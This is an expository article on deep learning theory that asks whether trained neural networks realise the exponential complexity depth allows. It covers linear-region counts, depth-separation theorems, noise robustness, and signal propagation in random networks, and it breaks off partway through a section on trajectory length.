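# Whether trained neural networks use the exponential complexity that depth makes possible

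## What is meant by complexity, depth and use

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple operation with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. The copies, called units, form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on a set of data.

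Theorists have proved that, with suitable weights, a deep network can compute functions with exponentially more pieces, folds or curvature than a shallow network of the same size can. Researchers disagree about whether training on data ever produces such weights. The answer also matters for understanding how trained networks work, because a function with astronomically many unrelated pieces could hardly be explained except by listing them.

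### A network small enough to work out by hand

Most of these theorems concern the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result z if z is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it outputs max(0, z). Take a network with one input x and three hidden units, "hidden" meaning that they sit between input and output:

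h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), h₃ = max(0, x − 2)

Let the output be f(x) = h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃. Each unit has one kink, at the point where it switches on, so the kinks lie at 0, 1 and 2. Between kinks, each unit is either zero or a straight line, so f is straight too.

| Range of x | Units that are on | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | h₁ | x |
| 1 to 2 | h₁, h₂ | 2 − x |
| above 2 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | x − 2 |

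The graph is flat, climbs to 1, falls back to 0 and climbs again, so three units give four linear pieces. With one input and one hidden layer, n units can give at most n + 1 pieces, because each unit adds at most one kink.

Now add a second hidden layer with a single unit, g = max(0, f(x) − ½). Since f passes through ½ three times, this unit switches on at x = ½, off at 3/2 and on again at 5/2, whereas a unit in the first layer can switch only once. The three switches occur together because f maps three separate points to the same value, so any later layer gives the same output for all three. This is called folding. Depth gains its advantage when folding is repeated, which lets a deep network produce sawtooth functions, zigzags whose number of teeth doubles with each fold. At the size of this example depth gains nothing, because g has five pieces and four units in a single layer could also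 produce five.

### How later layers bend and split boundaries

With two inputs, x and y, a first-layer unit switches along a line instead of at a point. With more inputs, it switches along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, and *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shapes that a second-layer boundary can then take.

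For example, suppose the first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, y), so that its lines are the two axes, and a second-layer unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). Where x and y are both positive, the unit switches along the diagonal x + y = 1. Where only x is positive, h₂ is zero and the unit switches along x = 1. Where only y is positive, it switches along y = 1, and where neither is positive, it stays off. From left to right, the boundary therefore follows y = 1 to the vertical axis, bends and runs diagonally down to the horizontal axis, then bends again and goes straight down. It cuts three of the four quadrants in two, which makes seven regions.

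Mathematicians call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) defines it as the set of all inputs that the earlier layers send onto the unit's flat boundary. First-layer boundaries do not bend, and the output layer adds no boundary because it applies no ReLU. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a later unit's boundary is flat inside each region made by the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with probability zero. Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, under mild conditions, the boundary bends exactly where it crosses an earlier layer's boundary.

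Each layer splits the regions formed by the previous layers. If every new unit split every existing region, the number of regions would multiply at each layer and so grow exponentially with depth. This extreme case requires weights that make each unit switch on and off many times as the input varies.

Authors count depth differently, which can cause confusion when a theorem depends on one extra layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, include the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Hanin and Rolnick say such a network has depth 1.

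### Activation patterns and linear regions

An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off for a given input. For f, the patterns that occur are 000, 100, 110 and 111, out of eight conceivable ones. A linear region is a connected part of input space on which the network computes a single affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The activation pattern determines the affine function, but the number of patterns can differ from the number of regions.

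A network can have more activation patterns than linear regions. The four units behind g switch at six different points and so produce seven patterns, but g has five linear regions. Its second-layer unit is off on both sides of 0 and on both sides of 2, so the first-layer kinks at those points do not affect the output. The two-input example has seven patterns and four linear regions for the same reason. Kinks can also cancel. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its two units produce two patterns but one linear region.

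Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent, and traced small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. In their example, a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still pairs each region with its own activation pattern and uses the number of regions as a measure of complexity.

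For most purposes, counting activation patterns instead of linear regions makes little difference. Hanin and Rolnick showed that for typical weights most activation regions have different affine functions, so the two counts are close. They differ greatly when, for instance, a whole layer is off over much of the input space. An upper bound on the number of patterns is also an upper bound on the number of linear regions, but a large number of patterns does not by itself make the function complicated.

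Counting the regions exactly is also infeasible for large networks. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a standard assumption about computation is wrong. In practice, researchers count the regions that a line or flat slice of the input space passes through.

### Other things that "complexity" can mean

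Region counts don't measure how steep the pieces are or how sharply they meet. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring trajectory length instead. A curve through input space has an image z(t) at each layer, and the trajectory length is the length of that image, ∫‖dz/dt‖dt. But a straight segment can become very long and stay straight, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They therefore also measured the total amount by which the curve's direction turns, and its curvature, which is 1/R where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at a point. If a layer enlarges a circle tenfold, the length grows tenfold, the curvature falls to a tenth, and the total turning stays at one full rotation.

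The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a ReLU network with one input and one output, it is the steepest slope. Poole and colleagues instead use the average factor by which a small random disturbance grows as it crosses one layer, and they call the network chaotic when that factor exceeds 1. Because the Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all pairs of inputs, it can be huge even when the average growth is modest.

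Frequency content is how much of a function lies in the rapid waves when the function is written as a sum of waves. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest complete specification of the function. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) identifies structure with compressibility in this sense. For example, a pendulum's positions over time fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position reproduce all of them.

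Three functions on the interval from 0 to 1 show how much these measures can differ. The first is the steep line 1000x. The second is a regular zigzag with a thousand teeth, each a thousandth high. The third uses straight lines to join 2,001 points that are evenly spaced along the interval and have heights drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| | Steep line | Fine zigzag | Random heights |
|---|---|---|---|
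| Linear regions | 1 | 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1,000 | 2 | just under 2,000 |
| Length of the interval's image | 1,000 | 2 | about 670 |
| Frequency content | mostly low | 1,000 cycles and above | spread from low to high |
| Shortest description | short | short | long, since it must list the heights |

The zigzag and the random function have the same number of regions, but only the zigzag can be described in a sentence. The steep line is five hundred times as long as the zigzag but has no kinks. An exponential result for one measure therefore does not establish anything about another without a proof that links them. The difference between region count and description length matters most for whether people can understand a network.

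### What a network can express and what it learns

Hanin and Rolnick drew three nested sets of functions that help to picture the dispute. The largest contains every function that a given architecture can express with any choice of weights. The middle set contains the functions that gradient descent has a non-negligible chance of reaching. The smallest contains the functions around which networks cluster at initialisation, when the weights are still random. Hanin and Rolnick offered the sets as an aid to intuition, not as formal definitions. This caution is fair because the middle set depends on the data and the training method, and the smallest depends on the scale of the random weights.

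A trained network therefore uses the exponential complexity of depth if the functions in the middle set, and not just some in the outermost set, grow exponentially more complex with depth by a stated measure.

Poole and colleagues concluded that functions that need depth are a normal product of deep networks rather than rare exceptions. Even a network with random weights, provided it is in the chaotic phase, computes functions whose total curvature grows "exponentially with depth but not width", and no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. On this view, the complexity is present before training begins and does not have to be built in by hand.

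Hanin and Rolnick (2019) take the opposing view in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They distinguish what a network could compute from its "practical expressivity", the behaviour of networks with the weights they have before, during and after training, and conclude that practical expressivity is far below the theoretical maximum. By their measures, the complexity of trained networks stays close to its level before training, and the constructions with exponentially many regions are fragile exceptions. Depth may help mainly by making networks easier to train.

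These positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because one concerns curvature in random networks at certain weight scales and the other concerns region counts at the scales people normally use. Neither follows from the hand-built examples, and Raghu and colleagues, who lean toward the exponential view, conceded that they knew of no evidence that a network trained on data ever resembles those examples. Researchers still separate the question of what deep networks can represent efficiently from the question of what training selects, as Zhao (2026) does in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

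### Decomposable "in principle"

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain trained networks by their internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as breaking a network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. A decomposition describes the network as parts that can each be understood alone and that together reproduce what the network does. The parts need not be units or layers, and Sharkey and colleagues think those are poor candidates, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

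That definition needs a limit on length, because it is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. A list of all the linear regions, each with its affine function, reproduces a ReLU network exactly, and anyone can understand a single entry. But a list with more entries than a person could read in a lifetime does not explain the network.

A short description of a network's function can match its outputs without describing how the network computes them. Between 0 and 3, the function f from the three-unit network equals the distance from x to the nearest even number, but the network computes it by adding three ramps, not by rounding. Outside that range the description fails. At x = 4, for example, the network outputs 2 but the distance is 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match of outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match of the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness, and they hold that interpretability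 needs explanatory faithfulness.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, turn these demands into conditions on a network's weights. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should matter for any one input, removing any combination of the others should leave the output intact, and each part should be simple. They assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and say that otherwise no decomposition into separable parts would be possible. This assumption concerns what training produces, so the existence of functions with exponentially many pieces neither proves nor refutes it.

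"In principle" means that such an account exists, whether or not any present method can find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that it does, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, people could understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory and thought. They do not argue that the principle is true, and they say it would fail if a network depended on concepts that nobody could translate into human terms. Today's tools can only weakly test whether such an account exists. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues has handled a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. If it failed on a larger model, the method could be at fault, or there could be no individual mechanisms to find. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an earlier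 method of this kind, mentions a network's individual mechanisms with the proviso "if such mechanisms exist".

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the search for one true decomposition. Biologists explain the same organism through cells, organs or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and a network might likewise allow several good accounts. If so, a network is decomposable in principle when at least one account is short enough to understand and faithful enough for its purpose, even if other, equally exact accounts have too many pieces to count.

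## Functions that deep networks represent cheaply and shallow ones cannot

The exponential claim rests on functions that theorists constructed by hand, each with a proof that small shallow networks cannot approximate it closely. The simplest applies the same fold many times.

### A million pieces from forty units

The tent map T takes a number x between 0 and 1. If x is at most ½, T doubles it. Otherwise T doubles its distance from 1, so the graph climbs from 0 to 1 and comes back down. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes the map with two ReLU units:

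T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

Below ½, only the first unit is active, and the slope is 2. Above ½, the second unit subtracts 4 from the slope, making it −2.

Applying T twice produces two tents, each half as wide as the original. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the same tent in reverse. For example, the inputs 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 become 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4 after one application, and all four become ½ after two. Each further application replaces the graph with two half-width copies of itself. After n applications, the result is a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ⁻¹ teeth and 2ⁿ linear pieces, each with slope 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ.

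Each step takes one hidden layer of two units, because the next layer's weights can perform the subtraction. A single hidden layer of m units can produce at most m + 1 linear pieces along a line, so it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 units to represent the sawtooth exactly.

| Folds | Units in the deep network | Linear pieces | Minimum units in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 31 |
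| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

With two folds, depth has no advantage, but with twenty, the single layer needs about 26,000 times as many units. The deep network also needs few distinct weights because all its layers do the same thing. Telgarsky (2015) noted in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* that a recurrent network, which applies one small block of units repeatedly, computes the sawtooth with the same number of weights regardless of the number of teeth.

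### Why a small shallow network cannot come close

Telgarsky counted how often a function can cross the height ½ to show that a shallow network cannot even approximate the sawtooth without copying every piece.

The proof starts from the fact that adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, because the sum can change slope only where one of the two does. Feeding one function into the other can give as many as ab, because each piece of the inner function may pass through every piece of the outer one. In a network with one input, a unit adds up the outputs of at most m units in the layer before, and its ReLU can at most double the number of pieces. After l layers there are therefore at most (2m)ˡ pieces, a bound with width in the base and depth in the exponent.

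At the 2ⁿ evenly spaced points 0, 1/2ⁿ, 2/2ⁿ and so on, the sawtooth's height alternates between 0 and 1. Suppose these heights are labels, and a function with t pieces is used to predict them, with a prediction of 1 where its value is at least ½ and 0 elsewhere. The function crosses ½ at most 2t − 1 times, even if it jumps between pieces, so it splits the points into at most 2t groups of consecutive points that share a prediction. Groups of one or two points hold at most 4t points altogether. In every larger group, at least a third of the predictions are wrong because the labels alternate. The share of wrong predictions is therefore at least (2ⁿ − 4t) / (3 · 2ⁿ).

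For twenty folds, a network with a single hidden layer of 131,071 units has at most 131,072 pieces, and the formula gives an error of one sixth, or about 175,000 wrong answers out of roughly a million. The network with forty units makes no errors.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument from selected points to an average over all inputs. "Telgarsky's theorem" below refers to this version. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average absolute error below 1/64 over the unit cube. The layer count includes the output unit, which applies a ReLU in this construction. The hard function is a sawtooth with k³ + 4 folds in the first input, and it ignores any other inputs.

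The theorem shows that depth saves units only when k is large. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem rules out only shallower networks with up to 1,024, so it does not show a saving. For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while a network with 20 layers needs more than a million units. Later work tightened the result. Zhao states a version in which the number of layers in the deep network grows as k² instead of k³, with an error of at least 1/32. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the lower bound on the shallow network's size from about 2ᵏ to about 2^(k²) for Telgarsky's pair of depths. It also replaces the single family of hard functions with a continuous range of them, though only for ReLU networks, whereas Telgarsky's theorem also covers several other kinds of unit.

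Telgarsky also proved that although depth gives a network exponentially many pieces, it doesn't give the freedom to set them independently. A deep network whose size grows as k³ can perfectly reproduce one particular labelling of about 2^(k³) points. But if the labels are random, the same architecture, whatever its weights, will usually get at least a quarter of them wrong on as few as k⁹ points, up to constants and logarithms.

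### Folding with several inputs

The sawtooth varies along one input only. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) gave the general account of folding in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Their simplest example maps a point (x, y) to (|x|, |y|), which takes four ReLU units because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This folds the plane's four quadrants onto one, so a boundary that a later layer draws in that quadrant appears in all four quadrants of the input.

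One layer can make many folds at once. Suppose p units receive the same input x and compute max(0, x), max(0, 2(x − 1)), max(0, 2(x − 2)) and so on. Adding their outputs with alternating signs gives a zigzag that maps each of the p intervals [0, 1], [1, 2], ..., [p − 1, p] onto [0, 1]. The three-unit function f worked out earlier is the case p = 3.

With n₀ inputs and n units in a layer, Montúfar and colleagues divide the units equally among the inputs, so that each input gets p = ⌊n/n₀⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down. The layer then lays p raised to the power n₀ separate cubes onto one cube, and the next layer folds that cube again. The last hidden layer does not fold. It cuts the remaining cube with hyperplanes into as many regions as possible, and unfolding copies these cuts into every cube. For L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, not counting the output layer, this proves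 that some choice of weights gives at least

(⌊n₁/n₀⌋ × ⌊n₂/n₀⌋ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋)^(n₀) × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

linear regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n.

A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units can divide its input space into 34,668,544 linear regions. The first layer uses 16 units for each input and maps a 16 × 16 grid of 256 squares onto a single square. The second layer does the same to that square, so 256² = 65,536 squares of the input space now map onto one. The third layer draws 32 lines across this square, which cut it into 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions, and each of the 65,536 squares is divided the same way. A single hidden layer with the same 96 units can make at most 4,657 regions, and it would need 8,327 units to match the deep network.

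The construction is close to the best possible. Raghu and colleagues proved an upper bound by showing that a new layer can cut each existing region into at most as many parts as the layer's hyperplanes would make alone. Here the limit is 529 parts per layer, or about 148 million regions after three layers, roughly four times what folding achieves. But the 34.7 million regions are copies of one pattern of 529 regions, repeated over a grid. Montúfar and colleagues wrote that such functions, however complicated, have an "intrinsic rigidity", and suggested that this may help deep networks generalise to new data.

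They also looked for folding in a trained network. They took two training examples that activated a hidden unit to a similar degree, adjusted one until the activations matched exactly, and treated the pair as points that the network had folded together. This is weak evidence, because even a linear unit with several inputs, which folds nothing, gives some different inputs the same value. In another experiment, they trained networks to separate two classes divided by a curved boundary. A network with two layers of ten units followed the boundary more closely, and with more linear pieces, than a network with one layer of twenty. This shows an advantage for depth at a small scale, but it isn't evidence of exponential growth.

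### What one extra layer can save

A function with many regions can still be approximated well by a simpler one. The fine zigzag in the earlier table has 2,000 regions but stays within a thousandth of zero. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, therefore studied approximation error directly, comparing networks that differ by one layer.

Eldan and Shamir proved a separation between networks with two hidden layers and networks with one, which they call depth 3 and depth 2 because they count the output layer. For every large enough number of inputs d, they found a function with values between −2 and 2 and a probability distribution over inputs. A depth-3 network of width proportional to d^(19/4) computes the function. Under that distribution, every depth-2 network has an average squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially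 with d, no matter how large its weights are.

Their function is approximately radial: it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers suit such a function because the first can approximate the squares of the inputs, whose sum is the squared distance, and the second can apply any one-dimensional function to that sum. With one hidden layer, each unit varies in only one direction, so its frequency content lies along a single line. Weighting by the input distribution thickens the line into a tube. A radial function spreads its frequency content evenly over all directions, and in high dimensions a few tubes cover almost none of them. Covering enough provably takes exponentially many tubes, and so exponentially many units.

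The function is also much less steep than a sawtooth, since its Lipschitz constant grows only polynomially with d. But the input distribution has heavy tails, so inputs far from the origin are not especially rare.

For ten years nobody extended this result to greater fixed depths. Telgarsky's theorem does not, because the depth of its efficient network has to grow. In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) found that one reason is that an ordinary proof would also settle old problems about threshold circuits. A threshold circuit is a network that takes inputs of 0 and 1, and each of its units outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise.

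Vardi and Shamir connected the two subjects by showing how to imitate a ReLU network of fixed depth with a network that is nearly all threshold circuit. The imitation rounds the inputs, writes them in binary, does the original network's arithmetic on the binary digits and converts the answer back into a number. If every such circuit could be reduced to depth k − 2 while keeping a reasonable size, the whole imitation could be reduced to depth k. So a proof that some function has an efficient network of a larger fixed depth but none of depth k would also show that some threshold circuit cannot be reduced to depth k − 2 while keeping a reasonable size.

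This holds for every k ≥ 4. A separation above depth 4 would settle an open problem about depth-2 circuits with unrestricted weights, and one above depth 5 would settle another by showing that some circuits need more than depth 3. Proofs for k ≥ 6 face a further obstacle, because Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1997 that a broad class of proof methods, called natural proofs, cannot establish such limits if a widely accepted conjecture in cryptography is true.

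The barrier holds when the target function does not take extremely large values, nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the distribution does not concentrate much probability in tiny intervals. It leaves open whether networks of some larger fixed depth can efficiently approximate functions that depth-3 networks cannot. However, Vardi and Shamir proved that, under similar conditions, the known examples cannot be used to settle this question. If a network of some fixed depth efficiently approximates a function that is radial or depends on only one input, a depth-3 network can too.

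*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) gets around the barrier and proves the first exponential separation between every pair of neighbouring depths, where depth is the number of hidden layers plus one. For every d and k from 2 upwards, there is a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, that a network of depth k + 1 and width at most Cd⁴ computes exactly, where C is a fixed constant. Any network of depth k and width at most 2ᵈ / (2d(k − 1)) approximates this function with an average squared error of at least 1/24.

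The construction starts with max(0, 1 − |u|), where u is one of the inputs. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no linear function can approximate it with an average squared error below 1/12. Each added layer then makes 2ᵈ tiny copies of the existing function, one near each corner of a cube. Safran moves the copies slightly off the corners and makes them so small that no hyperplane can touch more than d of them. The units in a first layer of width w therefore switch on or off within at most wd copies. On the other copies, the layer is linear and can merge with the next one. This leaves a network with one layer fewer that has to approximate the previous hard function. Repeating the argument k − 1 times gives an error of at least (1/12)(1 − wd/2ᵈ)ᵏ⁻¹, which stays above 1/24 at the widths in the theorem.

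This gap also requires a fairly large number of inputs, d. With k = 3 and d = 20, the theorem excludes networks of width up to about 13,000, which is less than d⁴ (160,000). With d = 50, it excludes widths up to about 5.6 trillion, far more than d⁴ (6.25 million).

### The price in steepness or distance

Safran has to shrink the copies by a factor of 2^(d³), up to a constant in the exponent, to keep any hyperplane from touching more than d of them. This makes the copies extremely steep. Safran removes the steepness by stretching the input space until the Lipschitz constant is 1, but this moves every input in the distribution exponentially far from the origin. Squeezing the inputs back into a region of ordinary size makes the Lipschitz constant exponential again, so rescaling cannot remove the exponential factor. The stretched inputs lie too far out to meet Vardi and Shamir's distance condition,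 so the construction has no known consequences for threshold circuits.

These numbers are far outside the range used in practice. With 20 inputs, d³ is 8,000, whereas double-precision numbers stop near 2¹⁰²⁴. Unless the constant in the exponent is small, a computer could not store a single input from the distribution in that format. Safran points out that the sawtooth has a similar problem. With twenty folds, its Lipschitz constant is 2²⁰, so changing the input by one millionth can move the output from 0 almost to 1.

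Safran proved one separation without this exponential scale. When every input lies between −1 and 1, a depth-4 network of polynomial width computes a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2√d, and any depth-3 network that computes the same function exactly needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer. But the theorem covers only exact agreement, and a much smaller depth-3 network may still approximate the function closely. Trained networks only approximate their targets, so this result is less relevant to them than a result about average error would be.

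One hidden layer is enough to approximate a function that is not steep, if only modest average accuracy is needed. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) considers functions on the same cube with Lipschitz constant L, and measures root-mean-square error over uniformly distributed inputs. If L and the permitted error ε stay fixed as the dimension d grows, a depth-2 network of width polynomial in d reaches that error. Its first-layer weights can even be random, so that only the output weights depend on the target. The proof writes the function as a sum of waves and drops the high-frequency ones, which contribute little when the function is not steep. Each remaining wave varies in only one direction, so a sum of ReLU units can approximate it.

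The width in this bound is polynomial in d, but the power of d grows in proportion to (L/ε)². For L = 1 and an error of 0.1, that ratio is 100, and a width of d¹⁰⁰ is as unattainable as an exponential one. The theorem also does not cover worst-case error or other input distributions, and real data are far from uniformly distributed in a cube. It does show that depth cannot give an exponential advantage over one hidden layer when the function is gentle, the average error is fixed and the inputs are evenly spread. Telgarsky's sawtooth is exponentially steep, and Eldan and Shamir use a heavy-tailed distribution and a Lipschitz constant that may grow with d. For trained networks, the question is therefore how steep their functions are across the range of the data, relative to the accuracy that matters.

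### How much noise the constructions survive

The constructions may also be too delicate to occur in practice. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. The network's weights have sizes of 1, 2 and 4 and its nonzero biases are ½, so the noise was typically between 2.5 and 20 per cent of each value. They concluded that weights that produce close to the maximum number of regions are numerically unstable.

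Yet Raghu and colleagues, who also doubt that trained networks resemble these examples, describe the weights in Montúfar and colleagues' construction as robust to small perturbations. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a small enough change in the weights cannot remove a linear region, because every region has some volume and the function changes continuously with the weights. This argument applies to any ReLU network with finitely many regions, including the sawtooth.

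Both findings hold, because they concern noise of very different sizes. In a sawtooth with twenty folds, each piece is about a millionth wide. If the first tent peaks slightly below 1, the other nineteen folds never receive the highest values, and the pieces those values would have produced are missing. A shortfall of one hundred-thousandth removes about ten pieces out of a million, and a shortfall of 0.1 removes about 105,000. If all twenty tents peak at 0.9, their slopes are 1.8 instead of 2, and the total distance the graph climbs and falls shrinks from 2²⁰ to 1.8²⁰, about an eighth of its original value.

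Even with this uniform shrinkage, the total grows exponentially with depth, but with a smaller base of 1.8. Independent noise can do more damage because it also shifts the biases. If all the values that reach a layer lie on one side of its peak, that layer does not fold at all. Safran's functions should tolerate far less noise than the sawtooth because their copies are exponentially small in d³.

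Montúfar and colleagues proved that their construction is robust to small changes in its weights, so the weights that give at least as many regions fill some volume of weight space. Weights drawn at random from a bounded range therefore have a nonzero chance of landing there, though they conceded that this chance may be very small. Gradient descent does not draw weights at random, so its chance of reaching them is a separate question.

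## Exponential growth of length and curvature in random networks, and what training does to it

Poole and colleagues claimed that random networks can be exponentially complex, based on formulas for how signals change from one layer to the next.

### How two inputs move apart

Poole and colleagues study random networks with N units in every layer. They draw the weights and biases from bell curves with mean zero, using variance v/N for each weight and b for each bias. Dividing by N keeps a unit's input about the same size whatever the layer's width, so v, called the weight variance below, sets how strong the weights are. They work in the limit of very wide layers, where random fluctuations average out and the same few formulas describe nearly every network. Their main example uses tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

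Let q be the average squared input to the units of a layer. In a wide layer these inputs follow a bell curve, so the next layer has

q′ = v · E[φ(√q · z)²] + b

where φ is the function that each unit applies, z is a bell-curve variable with variance 1, and E is the average over z. With tanh units, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers.

Now feed in two inputs, and let c be the correlation between their signals, which is 1 if the signals are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once both signals have size q*, the next layer has

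c′ = (v · E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + b) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ are bell-curve variables with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always gives c′ = 1. For nearly identical inputs, a correlation of 1 − ε becomes about 1 − χ₁ε, where

χ₁ = v · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

The squared distance between the signals is proportional to 1 − c. One layer therefore multiplies small squared distances by the stretch factor χ₁, and small distances by √χ₁. The weights contribute the factor v to χ₁, and each unit contributes the square of its slope. For tanh, this square is at most 1 and falls towards 0 as the unit saturates.

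When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. Nearby inputs converge, and a very deep network gives almost the same output for every input. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs separate until their correlation settles at a value below 1, typically after about 20 layers. The boundary at χ₁ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. Simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer follow these formulas closely.

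### Twenty layers of stretching

For a tanh network without biases and with weight variance v = 6.3, the first formula gives q* ≈ 4. At that signal size, the average squared slope of tanh is about 0.256, so χ₁ ≈ 6.3 × 0.256 ≈ 1.61. Twenty layers multiply small squared distances by 1.61²⁰, or about 14,000, and the distances themselves by about 118.

The same factor applies to every short arc of a curve, so after twenty layers the image of a circle in input space is about 118 times as long as the original. But tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the curve has to keep turning back on itself as it lengthens.

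Poole and colleagues track this with a formula for the curvature κ, rescaled so that it doesn't depend on width:

κ′² = κ²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁², where χ₂ = v · E[φ″(√q* · z)²]

The first term describes how stretching flattens the curve. The second describes the new bending that the curvature of tanh adds. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, so κ approaches a fixed value while the length keeps growing exponentially. Total turning is curvature multiplied by length, so it grows exponentially too.

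In the example, κ rises from 0.5 to about 1.9. The original circle turns through one rotation, and its image turns through about 118 × 3.8, or 450 rotations. Ten more layers would multiply the number of rotations by about 11. Widening the layers would not affect these figures, because the formulas no longer contain N.

A single hidden layer cannot stretch a curve like this. As the input goes once around the circle, the output of each tanh unit rises once and falls once, so it moves at most 4 in total. With the same rescaling for width, the length of the image is at most 4√N. Doubling this limit takes four times as many units, whereas the deep network in the example doubles the curve's length with three more layers.

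This comparison is weaker than the approximation theorems for sawtooth functions because it limits only the length of the hidden layer's image, which large output weights could stretch. In a further experiment, Poole and colleagues fitted only the output weights of random networks to a random target. Deep networks captured the target's high-frequency content, but networks with one hidden layer did not, even with 10,000 units.

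They also traced decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes, backwards through random networks. A flat boundary in the last layer corresponds to a curved one in input space, and some of its curvatures grew exponentially with depth.

### Trajectory length, and a missing 2

Raghu and colleagues proved lower bounds on trajectory length for two kinds of unit with linear pieces. One is the ReLU. The other is hard tanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range. They consider a curve that is not a straight line and a random network with k units in each layer. Their published theorem states that, up to constants, the expected length of the curve's image at layer d is at least the original length multiplied by

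- (√(vk/(k + 1)))ᵈ for ReLU
- (√(vk/(v + b + k√(v + b))))ᵈ for hard tanh.

Depth appears in the exponent and width only in the base. For wide hard-tanh networks without biases, the base is close to the fourth root of v, so the base exceeds 1 when v does.

For hard tanh, they also connected length to the number of transitions, meaning the times a unit switches from one linear piece to another as the input moves along the curve. If the weights are large, almost every unit outputs −1 or 1 and occasionally jumps between them. Each jump adds a similar amount to the length, so the length is proportional to the number of transitions. The proof assumes this saturation, but in their experiments the relation was also linear where the assumption failed.

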